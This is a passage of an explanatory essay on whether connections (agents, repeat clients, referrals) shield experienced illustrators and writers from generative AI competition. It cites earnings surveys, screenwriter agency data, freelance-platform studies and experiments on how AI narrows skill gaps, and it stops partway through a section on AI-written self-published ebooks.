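# Do connections protect experienced creative workers from generative AI? Agents, publishers, networks and newcomers

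## How creative freelancers find work and who decides

Illustrators, authors, translators, photographers and designers mostly work freelance. They sell one job or one work at a time, and get much of that work through an agent, an editor who bought their last book, or a former client who recommends them. Generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, can now supply some of what clients used to commission. One view is that connections will protect established workers from this competition, while beginners will lose the small jobs that would have helped them make connections. A rival view is that AI reduces the value of experience, so people near the top of the market have at least as much to lose as anyone else. To judge between these views, we need to know how clients handed out work before AI arrived.

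A *gatekeeper* is a person or firm whose decision lets a worker reach paid commissions or an audience. Agents and book editors are gatekeepers, and so are art directors, who choose the pictures for magazines, book covers and advertisements. In a *relationship market*, most work comes through agents, repeat clients and referrals. In a *platform market*, freelancers bid openly for jobs on a website such as Upwork, and clients judge them by their ratings and past jobs. A *newcomer* is someone of any age with few or no paid commissions and no agent or regular clients. An *experienced worker* has a record of paid commissions, with or without good connections.

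### From first job to regular work

Louise Chappell and Becky Bolton began illustrating together in 2007 as Good Wives and Warriors. Bolton recalls in Creative Bloq's *The illustrator's guide to getting an agent* that they first chased work "usually for no money" to build a portfolio. They then won the Young Illustrators Award, which led the watchmaker Swatch to see their work and give them their first big commission. Once their portfolio had begun to look professional, the Australian agency Jacky Winter signed them in Melbourne, where Bolton was living.

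Illustrators who haven't won a prize write to art directors one by one. City Tech's teaching material *Freelancing Getting Clients* (2023) explains how to compile a list of names from market directories with more than 1,000 listings and from annual volumes of prize-winning illustration, which name the art director and company behind each job. Illustrators approach agencies in much the same way. An illustrator writing for Illustration Age (2019) sent handwritten cards to fewer than ten agencies in 2014, and two of them, both in London, replied favourably. By then the illustrator had freelanced successfully for a year and had better-known clients in their portfolio. Getting those first good clients was harder than getting an agent.

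Repeat work arises partly because art directors commission people they already have in mind. In Penguin's *How to find an illustration agent*, Jodie Hodges, an agent at United Agents, says she goes through portfolios with editors and art directors, and mails them when one of her illustrators has something new. She hopes somebody in an art department will print out an image and keep it above their desk, so that the choice is already partly made when a suitable project comes along. Another illustrator whose work would suit the project equally well may never hear about it. The illustrator whose image is above the desk then has a *structural advantage*, meaning a better chance of getting work because of their position (contacts, representation, contracts) and not the quality of their work. Class, disability and gender all affect who gets into such a position.

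Having an agent does not guarantee steady work, however. Bolton told Creative Bloq that she and Chappell had been "very naive" to expect a constant flow of well-paid jobs from their agency, and that they still promote themselves. Mike Perry, a designer with a 32-year career and three agents, said much the same.

A novelist usually needs an agent before she can reach a publisher. Virtually no editor at a large general publisher will read a manuscript that arrives without one, according to the Authors Guild's *Literary Agents and Agency Agreements* (2022), a chapter in a legal guide for American writers. Poetry, genre fiction, textbooks and picture books are exceptions. So the novelist finishes the book unpaid and lists at least fifty suitable agents. She sends a one-page query letter to five or ten of them at a time and waits six to eight weeks before trying the next batch. Some established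 agents read only queries referred by an existing client. If an agent says yes, the agent then goes through the same process with editors. Even a powerful agent may need twenty or thirty submissions before a publisher accepts the book.

After a novelist's first book, the agent helps plan the next one based on how the first sold. Clementine Collett, who surveyed British novelists for the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, notes that most rely on other income, such as freelance copywriting or translation. A novelist can therefore depend on relationships to sell her books but find the work that pays her rent in a much more open market.

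### What an agent does for the money

Agents first give freelancers access to work, and then negotiate for them. Illustration agents set fees, price the rights to reuse a picture, limit rounds of revisions and chase invoices. The agent Kat Irannejad says in True Grit Texture Supply's *Kat Irannejad* that many illustrators "get squeamish" about negotiating budgets or do not know what to ask for. Literary agents try to sell the narrowest set of rights for the largest *advance*, a payment the publisher makes before the book has earned anything. Once sales have covered the advance, the author receives *royalties*, a percentage of the price or of the publisher's receipts.

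Griffith Review's *A race to the bottom?* describes a debut novelist who had just accepted a two-book deal with a major publisher. During the negotiations, the publisher proposed withholding any royalties from her first novel until she submitted her second. Her advance was too small to support her while she wrote the second book, so the clause would have withheld her earnings when she needed them. Her agent scoffed at the idea and told the publisher not to suggest it again.

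This is one secondhand anecdote, but it shows what an agent can do even when the manuscript and the author's record stay the same. The agent knew that the clause was out of line and could refuse it without a beginner's fear of losing the deal. According to the essay, new writers in Australia, where agents are less common, would probably have signed.

Literary agents typically keep 15% of sales in the home market and 20% of overseas, film and television sales, according to Jericho Writers' *Literary Agent Fees*. Illustration agents charge more, and commissions of 25% or above are not unusual, according to Falmouth University's *Should I get an illustration agent?* The London agency Handsome Frank told True Grit Texture Supply's *The Artists Guide to Illustration Agents* that it charges 33%, or 25% on editorial work for newspapers and magazines. Editorial budgets are smaller and the jobs need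 less negotiation, the agency's Jon Cockley explained in Creative Bloq's *How to get more from your agent*.

If an agent takes 33%, an illustrator who could have earned £1,000 alone needs the agent to secure a fee of about £1,490 to break even. At a literary agent's 15%, the fee needed is about £1,180. Agents say that they exceed the break-even fee on large projects, and that many of the jobs would never have reached the artist without them. The second claim matters more for judging the value of connections, but outsiders can hardly check it because nobody observes which jobs an illustrator would have found without help.

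An agent's interests do not match the client's perfectly either. In the early twentieth century the Society of Authors, the British writers' body, advised its members to be wary of agents. *Modern literary agent* (Phillips, 2020) recounts the suspicion that agents could place more books, and earn more overall, by keeping royalty rates low enough to please publishers. Agents rely on good relationships with publishers to get their calls answered, which gives them a reason not to push too hard. Some illustrators work without an agent, and Creative Bloq's *Finding an agent* notes that they can still have a successful freelance career.

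### Why there are gatekeepers

The volume of queries is part of the explanation. According to the Authors Guild, literary agents who are open to new clients receive dozens of queries a day. Two dozen a day is about 6,000 in a working year, far more than one person could read properly, let alone sell. Editors rely on agents to do this sorting, and agents leave some of it to their existing clients by favouring writers those clients refer.

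Gatekeepers need judgement because quality is hard to measure. If it were easy, a test could do the sorting, however large the numbers. In *Contracts Between Art and Commerce*, the economist Richard Caves (2003) derives the usual contracts of the arts from a few basic traits of the business. Nobody can predict how consumers will value a new work, and all the costs are *sunk*, so a publisher cannot recover the money spent on a book that fails. Publishers and studios therefore like contracts that let them decide in stages whether to continue, as they learn more. They also like contracts that cover several successive works by the same artist. The debut novelist's two-book deal is an example, and the clause her agent rejected would have given the publisher more control over the second book.

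Buyers who cannot judge the work in advance judge the person instead, and rely on someone who has been right before. In *Organizational Mediation of Project-Based Labor Markets*, the sociologists Bielby and Bielby (1999) describe this as the standard account of Hollywood talent agencies, and quote the media scholar Todd Gitlin's remark that if agents did not exist, "they would have to be invented". In this account, brokers build reputations by repeatedly matching artists to projects that succeed, and producers use those reputations to reduce their own uncertainty.

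For an author, having a sales record is better than having none only if the earlier books sold well. *Merchants of Culture* (2010), John Thompson's study of the book trade, explains that publishers can look up those sales, and modest figures count against the next book. A first novelist has no figures, so an enthusiastic editor can still imagine a bestseller.

Platform markets sort freelancers through open bidding, reviews and search rankings. A newcomer can bid on her first day without anyone's permission, which no agent or large publisher allows. But she starts with an empty profile among rivals who have hundreds of reviews, and how many clients see her depends on the site's search ranking. Once she has a record, every client on the site can see it, along with her competitors' prices. An art director who phones a familiar illustrator may not compare her with anyone else. Workers hired through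 relationships are therefore harder to undercut, at least while the art director keeps the job and the budget. Work can also move from platforms to relationships, since a client first met on a platform can become a regular who never posts a job publicly again.

### How unevenly the money falls

Most people in these trades earn little from them. *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022) surveyed members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for the copying of writers' work. Authors who spent at least half their working time writing had a median income from self-employed writing of £7,000 in the tax year 2020/21. The median was £8,000 in the previous year, before the pandemic, and £11,329 in the 2018 survey, adjusted for inflation. Including income from other jobs, these authors' median personal income was about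 £21,500.

The £7,000 figure is a rough guide, because only 2,759 of some 60,000 writers responded to the survey and the figure is based on 588 of them. In September 2026, ALCS's *Our response to the Freelancer Champion appointments* (2026) still cited the survey as the society's most recent research on earnings.

Visual artists had median earnings of £12,500 in a 2024 report on more than 1,200 artists, down from £16,000 in 2010, according to University of Glasgow's *Research into artists' earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities*. Martin Kretschmer, who designed the framework for the surveys and directs the Glasgow research centre CREATe, told the centre that this is a fall of almost 50% after inflation, while the university's announcement puts it at 40%. Illustrators and photographers both had medians of £12,500 and painters about £7,500, according to The Art Newspaper's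 *UK artists earning as little as £7500 per year says new report* (2024).

Authors' incomes are very unequal, which the averages don't show. In the 2022 survey, the top tenth of authors received about 47% of respondents' total personal income, including income from other jobs. An earlier survey, summarised in Queen Mary University of London's *Bottom 50 per cent of UK authors made less than £10,500*, found that in 2013 the top 5% received 42% of income and the bottom half 7%.

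Two theories explain such slopes differently. The economist Sherwin Rosen, in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), started from differences in talent. Readers do not accept two mediocre novels as a substitute for one good one, and a publisher can print the good one for a million people at little extra cost per copy, so a slightly better author can capture a vastly larger market. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), described how eminent scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work, and how that credit brings the resources for more work. Through this process, often called cumulative advantage, two equally talented people can end up with very different careers because one had an early break. Good Wives and Warriors won a prize that led to work for Swatch, which strengthened their portfolio before an agency took them on. That sequence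 fits Merton's theory, and also Rosen's if the jury picked the best entry.

### How much of the gap is due to the agent?

Thomas and colleagues found that a third of the authors who mainly write had an agent in the past year. Their median writing earnings were £10,000, compared with £1,500 for those without an agent. The researchers warn that higher earnings may be a cause of having an agent as well as a result, since agents prefer writers who already sell. This is a *selection effect*, a difference that existed before the supposed cause but looks like its result. Having an agent also did not guarantee stable earnings. The median for authors with agents had fallen from £15,000 in the survey covering 2016/17, while the median for those without was unchanged.

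Bielby and Bielby followed 8,819 film and television writers who had worked at least once between 1982 and 1992. They used the records of the Writers Guild of America, West, whose agreement with producers covered nearly all Hollywood screenwriting. For 1987, 1990 and 1992, they also knew who represented each writer. They separated about fifteen "core" agencies from the hundreds of others. Ordinary agencies placed clients on other people's projects for a 10% commission. Core agencies also created projects, assembling the writer, director and cast and selling the package to a studio or network.

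| Writer's representation | Working in 1987 | Working in 1992 | Median earnings of those working, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core agency | 91% | 68% | $100,000 |
| Other agency | 84% | 47% | $37,600 |
| None | 24% | 27% | $24,000 |

These raw gaps partly reflect selection, because elite agencies courted successful writers and might drop those whose prospects dimmed. Bielby and Bielby therefore compared writers of the same age, sex, minority status and years in the guild. Writers with an ordinary agent had 3.8 times the odds of working (the chance of working divided by the chance of not working) of those without an agent. After they also controlled for earnings over the previous four years, the multiple fell to 2.4, and writers with a core agency had odds 25% higher still. If a writer without an agent had a 30% chance of working, a comparable writer would have about a 51% chance with an ordinary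 agent and 56% with a core one.

Among working writers with similar past earnings, those with an ordinary agent earned no more than those without one, while those with a core agency earned over $20,000 more a year. Ordinary agents seem to have helped writers find work without raising their pay.

The benefit of a core agency was largest for writers with no earnings in the previous four years. The effect of recent success on the chance of work was also a quarter to a third weaker for core clients than for other writers. This suggests that a strong connection could substitute for a track record and that connections don't belong only to veterans, although a beginner still had to persuade one of the fifteen agencies to take her.

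The study leaves some doubt about cause. Past earnings do not measure the promise an agent sees in an unsold script, and if agents choose clients for that promise, part of the clients' apparent advantage reflects their skill. Hollywood's core agencies could also launch projects, which literary and illustration agents do not ordinarily do. The result is good evidence that position matters in a creative market even among people with similar records, but weaker evidence of how much it matters to a book illustrator in London.

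### Skill, experience, reputation and connections

The word "established" is used for four different things, and a freelancer can have some without the others. *Skill* is how well someone does the work. Buyers can judge it only by looking at the work, and they often disagree. *Years of experience* are easy to count but don't guarantee skill or contacts. *Public reputation* is what any stranger can look up, such as prizes, credits, sales and platform ratings. *Private connections* exist between particular people, as when an art director knows from three past jobs that an illustrator delivers on time and takes corrections well.

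Among screenwriters with the same recent earnings and representation, those with more years in the business were less likely to be working. For someone with the median nine years, one more year lowered the odds by 8%. Recent success greatly improved the odds, but writers who had earned between $1 and $5,000 over the previous four years had slightly worse odds than those who had earned nothing, much as Thompson would lead one to expect. By contrast, Creative United's *Understanding UK artists' livelihoods* found the highest earners among British artists aged 45 to 64, with younger and older artists earning the least. But the survey compares age groups without adjusting for other differences, so it cannot separate the effect of years from that of the reputation and contacts artists build over time.

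An agent can give an illustrator both public reputation and private connections. Anyone can see that a respected agency represents the illustrator, which helps their reputation as a prize would. The agent also talks privately with art directors about upcoming jobs. A top-rated freelancer on a platform has a public reputation and probably some skill, but may not know any art directors.

The four also stop helping freelancers in different ways. Skill loses value when buyers no longer need it or find it cheaper elsewhere. Public reputation fades as tastes change, and in Hollywood it faded within about four years. A private connection can end suddenly. When an art director retires, an illustrator who depended on her loses that source of work, even though the illustrator is as skilled, experienced and well known as before.

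## The case that connections protect experienced workers

People who expect connections to protect experienced workers usually accept that AI is taking commissions, but they think it will take the cheap, routine ones from clients who never cared who drew the picture. Jon Cockley, co-founder of the agency Handsome Frank, predicts in *Rothko vs The Robots* that AI pictures will flood the market and be worth very little, because anyone will be able to make one easily. He writes that artists who communicate something of themselves "will surely rise in value, just like an original Rothko".

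Art directors may also take the illustrators' side. In *Is AI really coming for your illustration career?* (2024), James Hughes, an agent at Folio Art, expects them to "fight hard to keep working with skilled human illustrators" because they do creative work themselves and have their own jobs to defend. He concedes that their bosses could overrule them. AI Central's early 2026 commentary *The Market for Imperfection* describes a market splitting into "illustration as commodity and illustration as authorship", with competent but undistinctive illustrators squeezed in between. An illustrator with a recognised style, an agent and loyal clients ought to be safe on the authorship side.

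Some agencies say this is already happening. Handsome Frank's other co-founder, Tom Robinson, said in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* that "we are the busiest we've ever been right now". But agencies have an interest in sounding busy, since clients and artists prefer successful agencies. Handsome Frank also represents only about 40 artists, whom it chose because it thought their work would sell. And illustrators who have given up rarely answer a trade magazine's call for comments. We can't work out from testimony like Robinson's how many experienced workers are safe, so we need to check separately the reasons connections might protect them.

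### Finding and checking a stranger

A client who hires a stranger has to find her, judge her samples and guess whether she will deliver on time. An art director who has already worked with an illustrator can skip most of this.

Generative AI has probably made strangers harder to judge. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before chatbots, a carefully tailored proposal helped an applicant win work. Raising the tailoring by one standard deviation, roughly from average to better than five in six proposals, improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal to clients because applicants who put effort into proposals were also more likely to complete the job. Once software could write a tailored proposal in seconds, clients gave tailoring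 much less weight, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Ratings and other visible facts about the workers could not make up for the missing information, since they accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

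However, clients on the same site did turn to ratings. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined more than 5 million applications from 2023, when Freelancer.com gave some members a tool that wrote their cover letters. After the launch, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the client fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score and a reply rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues suggest this shift could favour established workers over newcomers, though they found no change in overall hiring or pay.

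Both studies covered jobs in coding or internet marketing, and neither measured private connections, but they still make the argument for connections more plausible. If proposals no longer reveal ability and ratings reveal little of it, an art director's memory of three good jobs by the same freelancer is more useful than it used to be.

Clients may also wonder whether a stranger made her samples herself. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, surveyed 145 people who hire through freelance platforms. The clients rated their confidence in recognising AI-assisted work at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people who suspect AI use penalise novices more heavily than established professionals.

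### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how a small difference in checking costs can decide who gets a job. Suppose a client needs one picture and chooses the option worth the most to her after she subtracts the price and the cost of checking.

| Option | Value to client | Price | Checking cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI image | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| Illustrator she knows | 1,000 | 450 | 20 | 530 |
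| Equally good newcomer | 1,000 | 450 | 150 | 400 |
| Better AI image, later | 600 | 50 | 0 | 550 |

The client hires the illustrator she knows. If that illustrator is booked up, the client chooses the AI image, which leaves her 450, over the newcomer's work, which leaves her 400. Before AI, the alternative to the newcomer might have been no picture at all, which would have left the client nothing, so she would have hired the newcomer. The newcomer now loses the job even though her work is as good as before and costs the same.

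When the value of the AI image rises to 600, it leaves the client with 550, and the known illustrator loses the job to AI as well. The newcomer loses it once an AI image is worth more than 450 to this client, and the known illustrator once it is worth more than 580. The gap of 130 is the difference between their checking costs. If AI images gain 50 in value each year, the connection keeps the known illustrator in work about two years and seven months longer than the newcomer. If they gain 130 a year, it keeps her in work one year longer. So as long as AI images keep improving in ways this client cares about, lower checking costs only delay the loss.

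The known illustrator could keep the job for longer by charging less. While the AI image is worth 500 to the client, she can charge up to 530 before the client does better with AI. If the AI image is worth 600, her limit is 430, slightly below her usual fee, and the newcomer's limit is 300. A well-connected illustrator may therefore stay busy while her rates fall. Lisa Sheehan told Creative Boom that she is busier than ever, but that clients now offer her £350 for some covers. She paid around £450 when she was commissioning cover art herself fifteen years ago. An agent's 25% commission would reduce the £350 to about £260. Sheehan did not blame AI for the low fees, and publishers have other reasons to cut budgets.

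The newcomer in the example also needs the known illustrator to be unavailable. According to Hughes, established illustrators with full diaries used to turn down low-paying jobs, which left that work for newer artists. By 2024 the trade had been quiet for over a year, and well-known illustrators had begun to consider those jobs. So connections can protect experienced workers while newcomers lose work, even when the client would never use AI.

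The protection would last longer if AI images had their own costs, or if clients valued something in a particular person's work that better software could not provide.

### Who can promise that a picture is human-made?

Audiences may object to AI images, and clients who use them may not own them. American copyright law protects only what a human has created, so a company that publishes an image straight from the software may be unable to stop a rival from copying it. Some companies address this in their contracts. A presentation by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit includes a sample clause in which a supplier promises that its own changes to any AI output are original enough for copyright. In the same presentation, the firm asks how the client would prove a breach, and whether proof would help much against a third party. In marketing, some brands now require the people they hire to get written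 consent before using AI, according to Digiday's *How generative AI is changing creator contracts*.

A promise that is hard to enforce is more credible from an agency with many regular clients, because it has a lot of future work to lose by breaking it. Jacky Winter's *AI Policy* (2025), from the agency that signed Good Wives and Warriors, guarantees that final artwork will be human-made unless the client agrees otherwise in writing. The guarantee does not cover earlier stages, where some of the agency's artists use AI for reference images, mood boards or variations on sketches. In Handsome Frank's *Looking Back to See The Future* (2026), Cockley reports that footage of artists at work has also become "almost an expected client request", because brands want to show the public that they paid a real artist.

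Suppose that legal doubts and the risk of a public backlash make the better AI image in the example worth 100 less to the client. The AI image then leaves the client with 450, and the known illustrator is ahead again at 530. The newcomer, at 400, still loses unless somebody vouches for her.

Vouching of this kind helped beginners on online platforms long before generative AI. Stanton and Thomas (2016), in *Landing the first job*, studied agencies that had formed in an online market where clients could hire freelancers directly. Inexperienced workers who belonged to an agency were much more likely to find jobs than similar workers on their own, and they earned more at the start of their careers. The advantage shrank once good workers without an agency had collected favourable reviews. If an agent's word cut the cost of checking the newcomer from 150 to 20, she would be worth exactly as much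 to the client as the illustrator the client already knew. The protection here comes from the connection, so an experienced worker without one doesn't get it.

A promise of human work helps only with clients who want it. Hwang and colleagues surveyed platform clients and found that 81% encouraged freelancers to use AI in some way, and 39% wanted them to use it as much as possible. Only 14% discouraged it entirely. Those clients were buying many kinds of services, and people who commission picture books may feel differently. Jacky Winter's *Dear Jacky* (2025) mentions clients who ban AI throughout their companies. It also describes clients who had picked an artist and then fed her work into an AI tool to produce imitations for a brief, sometimes before she had agreed to take the job.

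### Clients who want a particular artist

For some commissions, an AI image is hardly a substitute. The fashion house Burberry had the printmaker Jonathan Gibbs carve its logo into a woodblock and filmed him for a social media campaign, according to his agency's representative in Creative Boom's *Six surprising illustration trends for 2026* (2025). The advertisement was partly about the artist's labour, so a generated picture of the logo would not have served the same purpose. Handsome Frank reports that Hermès commissioned more than 50 illustrators, animators and other visual artists for its social media in 2025, and that its own artists also worked for Christian Dior and Jimmy Choo.

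Agents can introduce illustrators to such clients. IllustrationX, an agency with more than 220 artists, publishes some of its booking data every quarter. According to the January edition of its *TrendX* (2026), the agency received over 40% fewer enquiries about comic art through its website between October and December 2025 than in the same period a year earlier. Yet two of its five busiest artists, and two of its five highest earners, worked in comic styles. The agency suspects that clients now use AI for ordinary comic-style pictures but still pay for artists with a strong personal style.

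Connections could also explain this pattern. Enquiries through a website probably come mostly from new clients, but the agency also has regular ones. The April edition of IllustrationX's *TrendX* (2026) mentions a "large volume of commissions" from a client network the agency has built since 1929. If those clients kept calling while new ones stopped, the best-known comic artists would have stayed near the top even without a more distinctive style.

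The published figures can't settle which explanation is right because they are rankings, and an artist can remain the agency's second-highest earner while earning less than the year before. The drop in enquiries may also have been brief. The July edition of IllustrationX's *TrendX* (2026) lists classic comic looks among the styles in demand and reports a significant increase in enquiries for one comic artist. But it also says the agency's market is "shifting beneath our feet" for economic and technological reasons.

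Marie-Christine Brisson, co-founder of the agency Colagene, told Creative Boom at the end of 2025: "One thing is certain, a return to handcrafted styles will come." She also hoped to see new forms of expression, but gave no figures for Colagene's bookings. The magazine spoke to seven artists' representatives and concluded that some artists and agents had thrived that year. AI Central reached a similar conclusion a few weeks later, but it adds little independent evidence because it relied partly on quotations from the same interviews, including Brisson's.

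### Living on repeat work

Connections can also keep a client from comparing a worker with the alternatives. Good relationships spare clients from searching again and drawing up new contracts, as Hwang and colleagues note from earlier research, and give freelancers steadier work. A publisher that has signed a novelist for two books doesn't consider other writers for the second. An art director who always phones the same illustrator may never check whether AI would be cheaper.

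Jessie Bayliss, a freelance illustrator, said in Creative Boom's *No, you're not imagining it* (2025) that she had earned about as much as in previous years, but "it's all been through repeat work", with barely any enquiries from new clients. Her existing clients were also lowering their budgets. Bayliss worried about new graduates, who have no repeat clients. But her own position is less secure than her income suggests, because every freelancer loses clients over time and she was gaining hardly any to replace them. One artist surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) was surviving on a single contract so specialised that it was hard to replace, and put this down to luck.

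Other experienced illustrators disagree about whether they are protected. Paul Ryding told Creative Boom that his 25th year as a freelancer was his best so far. He was turning down projects, and he credited selling his work as "handcrafted" and "human-made". In the same article Kyle Webster, an illustrator who used to work for Adobe, said that he had attended six conferences in a year and that most of the freelance artists he met without agents were struggling. This may suggest that agents help, but Webster did not say how the artists with agents were doing.

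Several of the experienced illustrators in a Creative Boom article were doing badly. Nadia Flower, who has an agent and has freelanced full-time for more than 15 years, said she had received two commissions all year and had taken a part-time job. Neil Stevens, an illustrator for over 12 years, used to earn £80,000 to £90,000 a year and expected barely £10,000 in 2025. Daniel Fishel had invoiced 77 assignments in 2020 and had reached 22 when he spoke to the magazine. They and others in the article blamed a weak economy and social media algorithms as well as AI, and one pointed to the number of illustrators looking for work.

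The same magazine thus found some veterans having their best year and others having their worst. These accounts show that a long career and an agent are not enough to keep someone in work. They don't show whether such people lost less than newcomers did, because the speakers are not a representative sample of either group. Lana Grushnik, a cartoonist who had no commissions in 2025, said that clients who still hire illustrators had become "like a private member club". Her description fits the view that connections protect those who have them, but someone without work has little way of knowing how well the illustrators who still get hired are doing.

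### Who can afford to refuse AI work?

A freelancer with enough good clients can turn down jobs that involve AI. This may protect her in the long run, because she avoids badly paid work correcting machine output and keeps a reputation that appeals to clients who want human work. An illustrator in the survey by Jiang and colleagues described a "somewhat curated clientele", many of whom hire the artist partly for not using generative AI.

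The most detailed account of such choices is *AI Rivalry as a Craft* (Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov, 2025), which draws on interviews with 25 writing professionals in the United States between March and June 2024. They included journalists, copywriters, screenwriters, authors and paralegals. They had 4 to 35 years of experience, just over 17 on average, and 12 were on a payroll. The researchers deliberately included people who used AI and people who resisted it.

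Some of those who resisted used their contacts to choose clients. They avoided job advertisements that mentioned AI, read other freelancers' reviews of employers and asked close-knit groups of colleagues on social media about a client before accepting work. One group kept a list of companies it considered safe. A brand writer in the group said that a reputation for favouring AI was a sure way "to end your career before it starts". Other writers described their work as "boutique" or "organic" to attract clients who would pay for human writing. A poet at a children's publisher compared this to printed books, which she thought had become more valued as objects after e-books arrived.

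Refusing was harder for people who needed the money or had less control over their work. When the brand writer's marketing agency told its staff to generate text with AI and then edit it, she complied but slipped in a few paragraphs of her own. A screenwriter who had once earned $10,000 for a script said that clients now wanted everything fast and for far less money. "I have no option but to say yes," she said. She did less research and fewer revisions, because otherwise the client would hire someone who used AI. Varanasi and colleagues point out that this may make it harder for her clients to tell her work from a machine's. A writer who can't afford to refuse may therefore damage the reputation that would have brought her better clients.

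The interviews show how connections help some writers to be selective, but not whether selective writers earned more or kept their clients longer, since the researchers didn't compare incomes. They also didn't interview a group of newcomers, who might have resisted AI just as strongly but with fewer clients to choose from.

One interview also casts doubt on the assumption that familiar workers take little effort to manage. The owner of a small publishing house for science-based content had replaced all of its writers with ChatGPT. The owner knew the writers well, had explained every edit to them and had comforted them when they fell behind, but they still missed deadlines. With ChatGPT, the owner said, "it's easy to keep beating on it and make it change". In the invented example, knowing an illustrator reduced the client's extra costs to 20. This owner had learned from experience that managing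 the writers cost far more than that, and this knowledge counted against them.

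## The case that AI weakens the advantage of experience

An experienced freelancer can charge more than a beginner partly because clients know her and partly because they expect better work. In the invented example of a client choosing a picture, both illustrators were equally good, so only the effort of checking them differed. People who think AI weakens this advantage mostly focus on the quality of the work. If a beginner with a chatbot writes nearly as well as a veteran, clients have less reason to pay the veteran's rate. Beginners can also publish without an agent, and AI can copy the styles that made established artists successful.

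### How far does AI close the gap in skill?

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the economists Noy and Zhang tested it on ordinary office writing. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they paid 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, to complete two short tasks each, such as writing a press release or a delicate email. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it.

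People without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Those with it finished 11 minutes sooner and got higher grades. With ChatGPT, participants who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved time. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so ChatGPT weakened the tendency of good writers to stay ahead.

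The gap narrowed largely because people handed in ChatGPT's text. About a third of those with access submitted it unedited, most of the others changed little, and users' grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. A client who wants that kind of text doesn't need a writer, experienced or not. Noy and Zhang also chose tasks that suited the software, because they didn't require knowing a particular company's products, checking facts or keeping up a consistent personal style.

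Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask the model GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. When 600 readers rated the stories, those by writers with access to five ideas scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than those by people who wrote alone. The usefulness score included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story.

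Nearly all of the benefit went to the less creative writers. Doshi and Hauser identified them with a test that asks for ten words as different as possible. With five ideas from the chatbot, the lowest scorers' stories were up to 27% better written and 23% more enjoyable, which put them level with the highest scorers. But the stories also became more alike, so a client who wants something unusual might still look for a writer who doesn't start from the chatbot's idea.

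Neither experiment compared beginners with veterans of a creative trade. Noy and Zhang's participants all had professional experience, and Doshi and Hauser didn't select people for creative work. Later studies looked at experience more directly. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which reviews the research, reports that inexperienced sales agents in online retail gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. It also finds that AI evens out performance when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, but not when users have to judge for themselves which advice to follow. Management consultants, for example, were less likely to reach the right answer with AI on a task beyond the model's abilities.

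The result closest to freelance work comes from an advertising experiment by Chen and Chan (2024), which *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes. Experts and non-experts wrote social media advertisements, and the researchers counted how many people clicked on them. Non-experts who wrote their own copy and asked a chatbot for feedback caught up with the experts. Experts who let the chatbot write the draft did worse than experts without AI.

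Suppose an experienced copywriter's advertisement is worth £600 to a client and a beginner's is worth £400. The client would pay up to £200 more for the experienced writer. If chatbot feedback raises the value of the beginner's advertisement to £550, the client will pay at most £50 more. This smaller premium is only an inference, because none of these experiments observed real fees. The client may still pay extra to avoid vetting a stranger.

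### Professional artists against laypeople

If expertise helps people use AI, experienced workers could keep their lead by using it too. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) tested whether expertise helps in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, which compared 50 professional artists, averaging 22 years in visual art, with 49 laypeople of similar education. In one task, participants had two minutes and 30 words to make an image generator reproduce a picture. In the other, they had to make an image as different from a picture as they could, with the opening words of their prompt fixed.

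The artists did better at both tasks. A program scored the likeness between images on a scale where 1 means identical. In the first task, the artists' copies scored around 0.9 and the laypeople's scored 0.03 lower. In the second, the laypeople's images scored 0.02 higher than the artists' for likeness to the picture they were meant to avoid resembling. The differences held after the researchers allowed for previous use of AI, but they were small. Being an artist explained about 3% of the variation in scores in the first task and 1% in the second.

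Everyone in the experiment used AI to make their pictures, so the experiment can't show how much AI narrowed the gap. The difference would probably have been much larger if both groups had drawn by hand. The artists were also no better at choosing the best of four generated images, though the four usually differed little.

Eisenmann and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, do the same tasks by writing prompts for the image generator. It matched the artists at copying and beat them on average in the creative task, although people made the best individual images. Skill at writing prompts therefore doesn't seem likely to keep experienced artists ahead for long. But a two-minute prompt leaves out most of what an illustrator does on a commission, including interpreting a vague brief and revising a picture after the client changes her mind.

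### Publishing without a gatekeeper

A writer can sell an ebook through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing without persuading an agent or editor. Some self-published books became bestsellers long before ChatGPT. AI has now made it much faster to write an ebook.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that about 100,000 new English-language ebooks appeared on Amazon each month until mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. They also ran 1,000-word previews of some 48,000 books through Pangram Labs' AI detector. The share of books in which it detected AI was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025.

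Few people read most of these books. Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of reader ratings, adjusted for how long each book had been available, as a stand-in for sales. Books with detected AI use had about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month.

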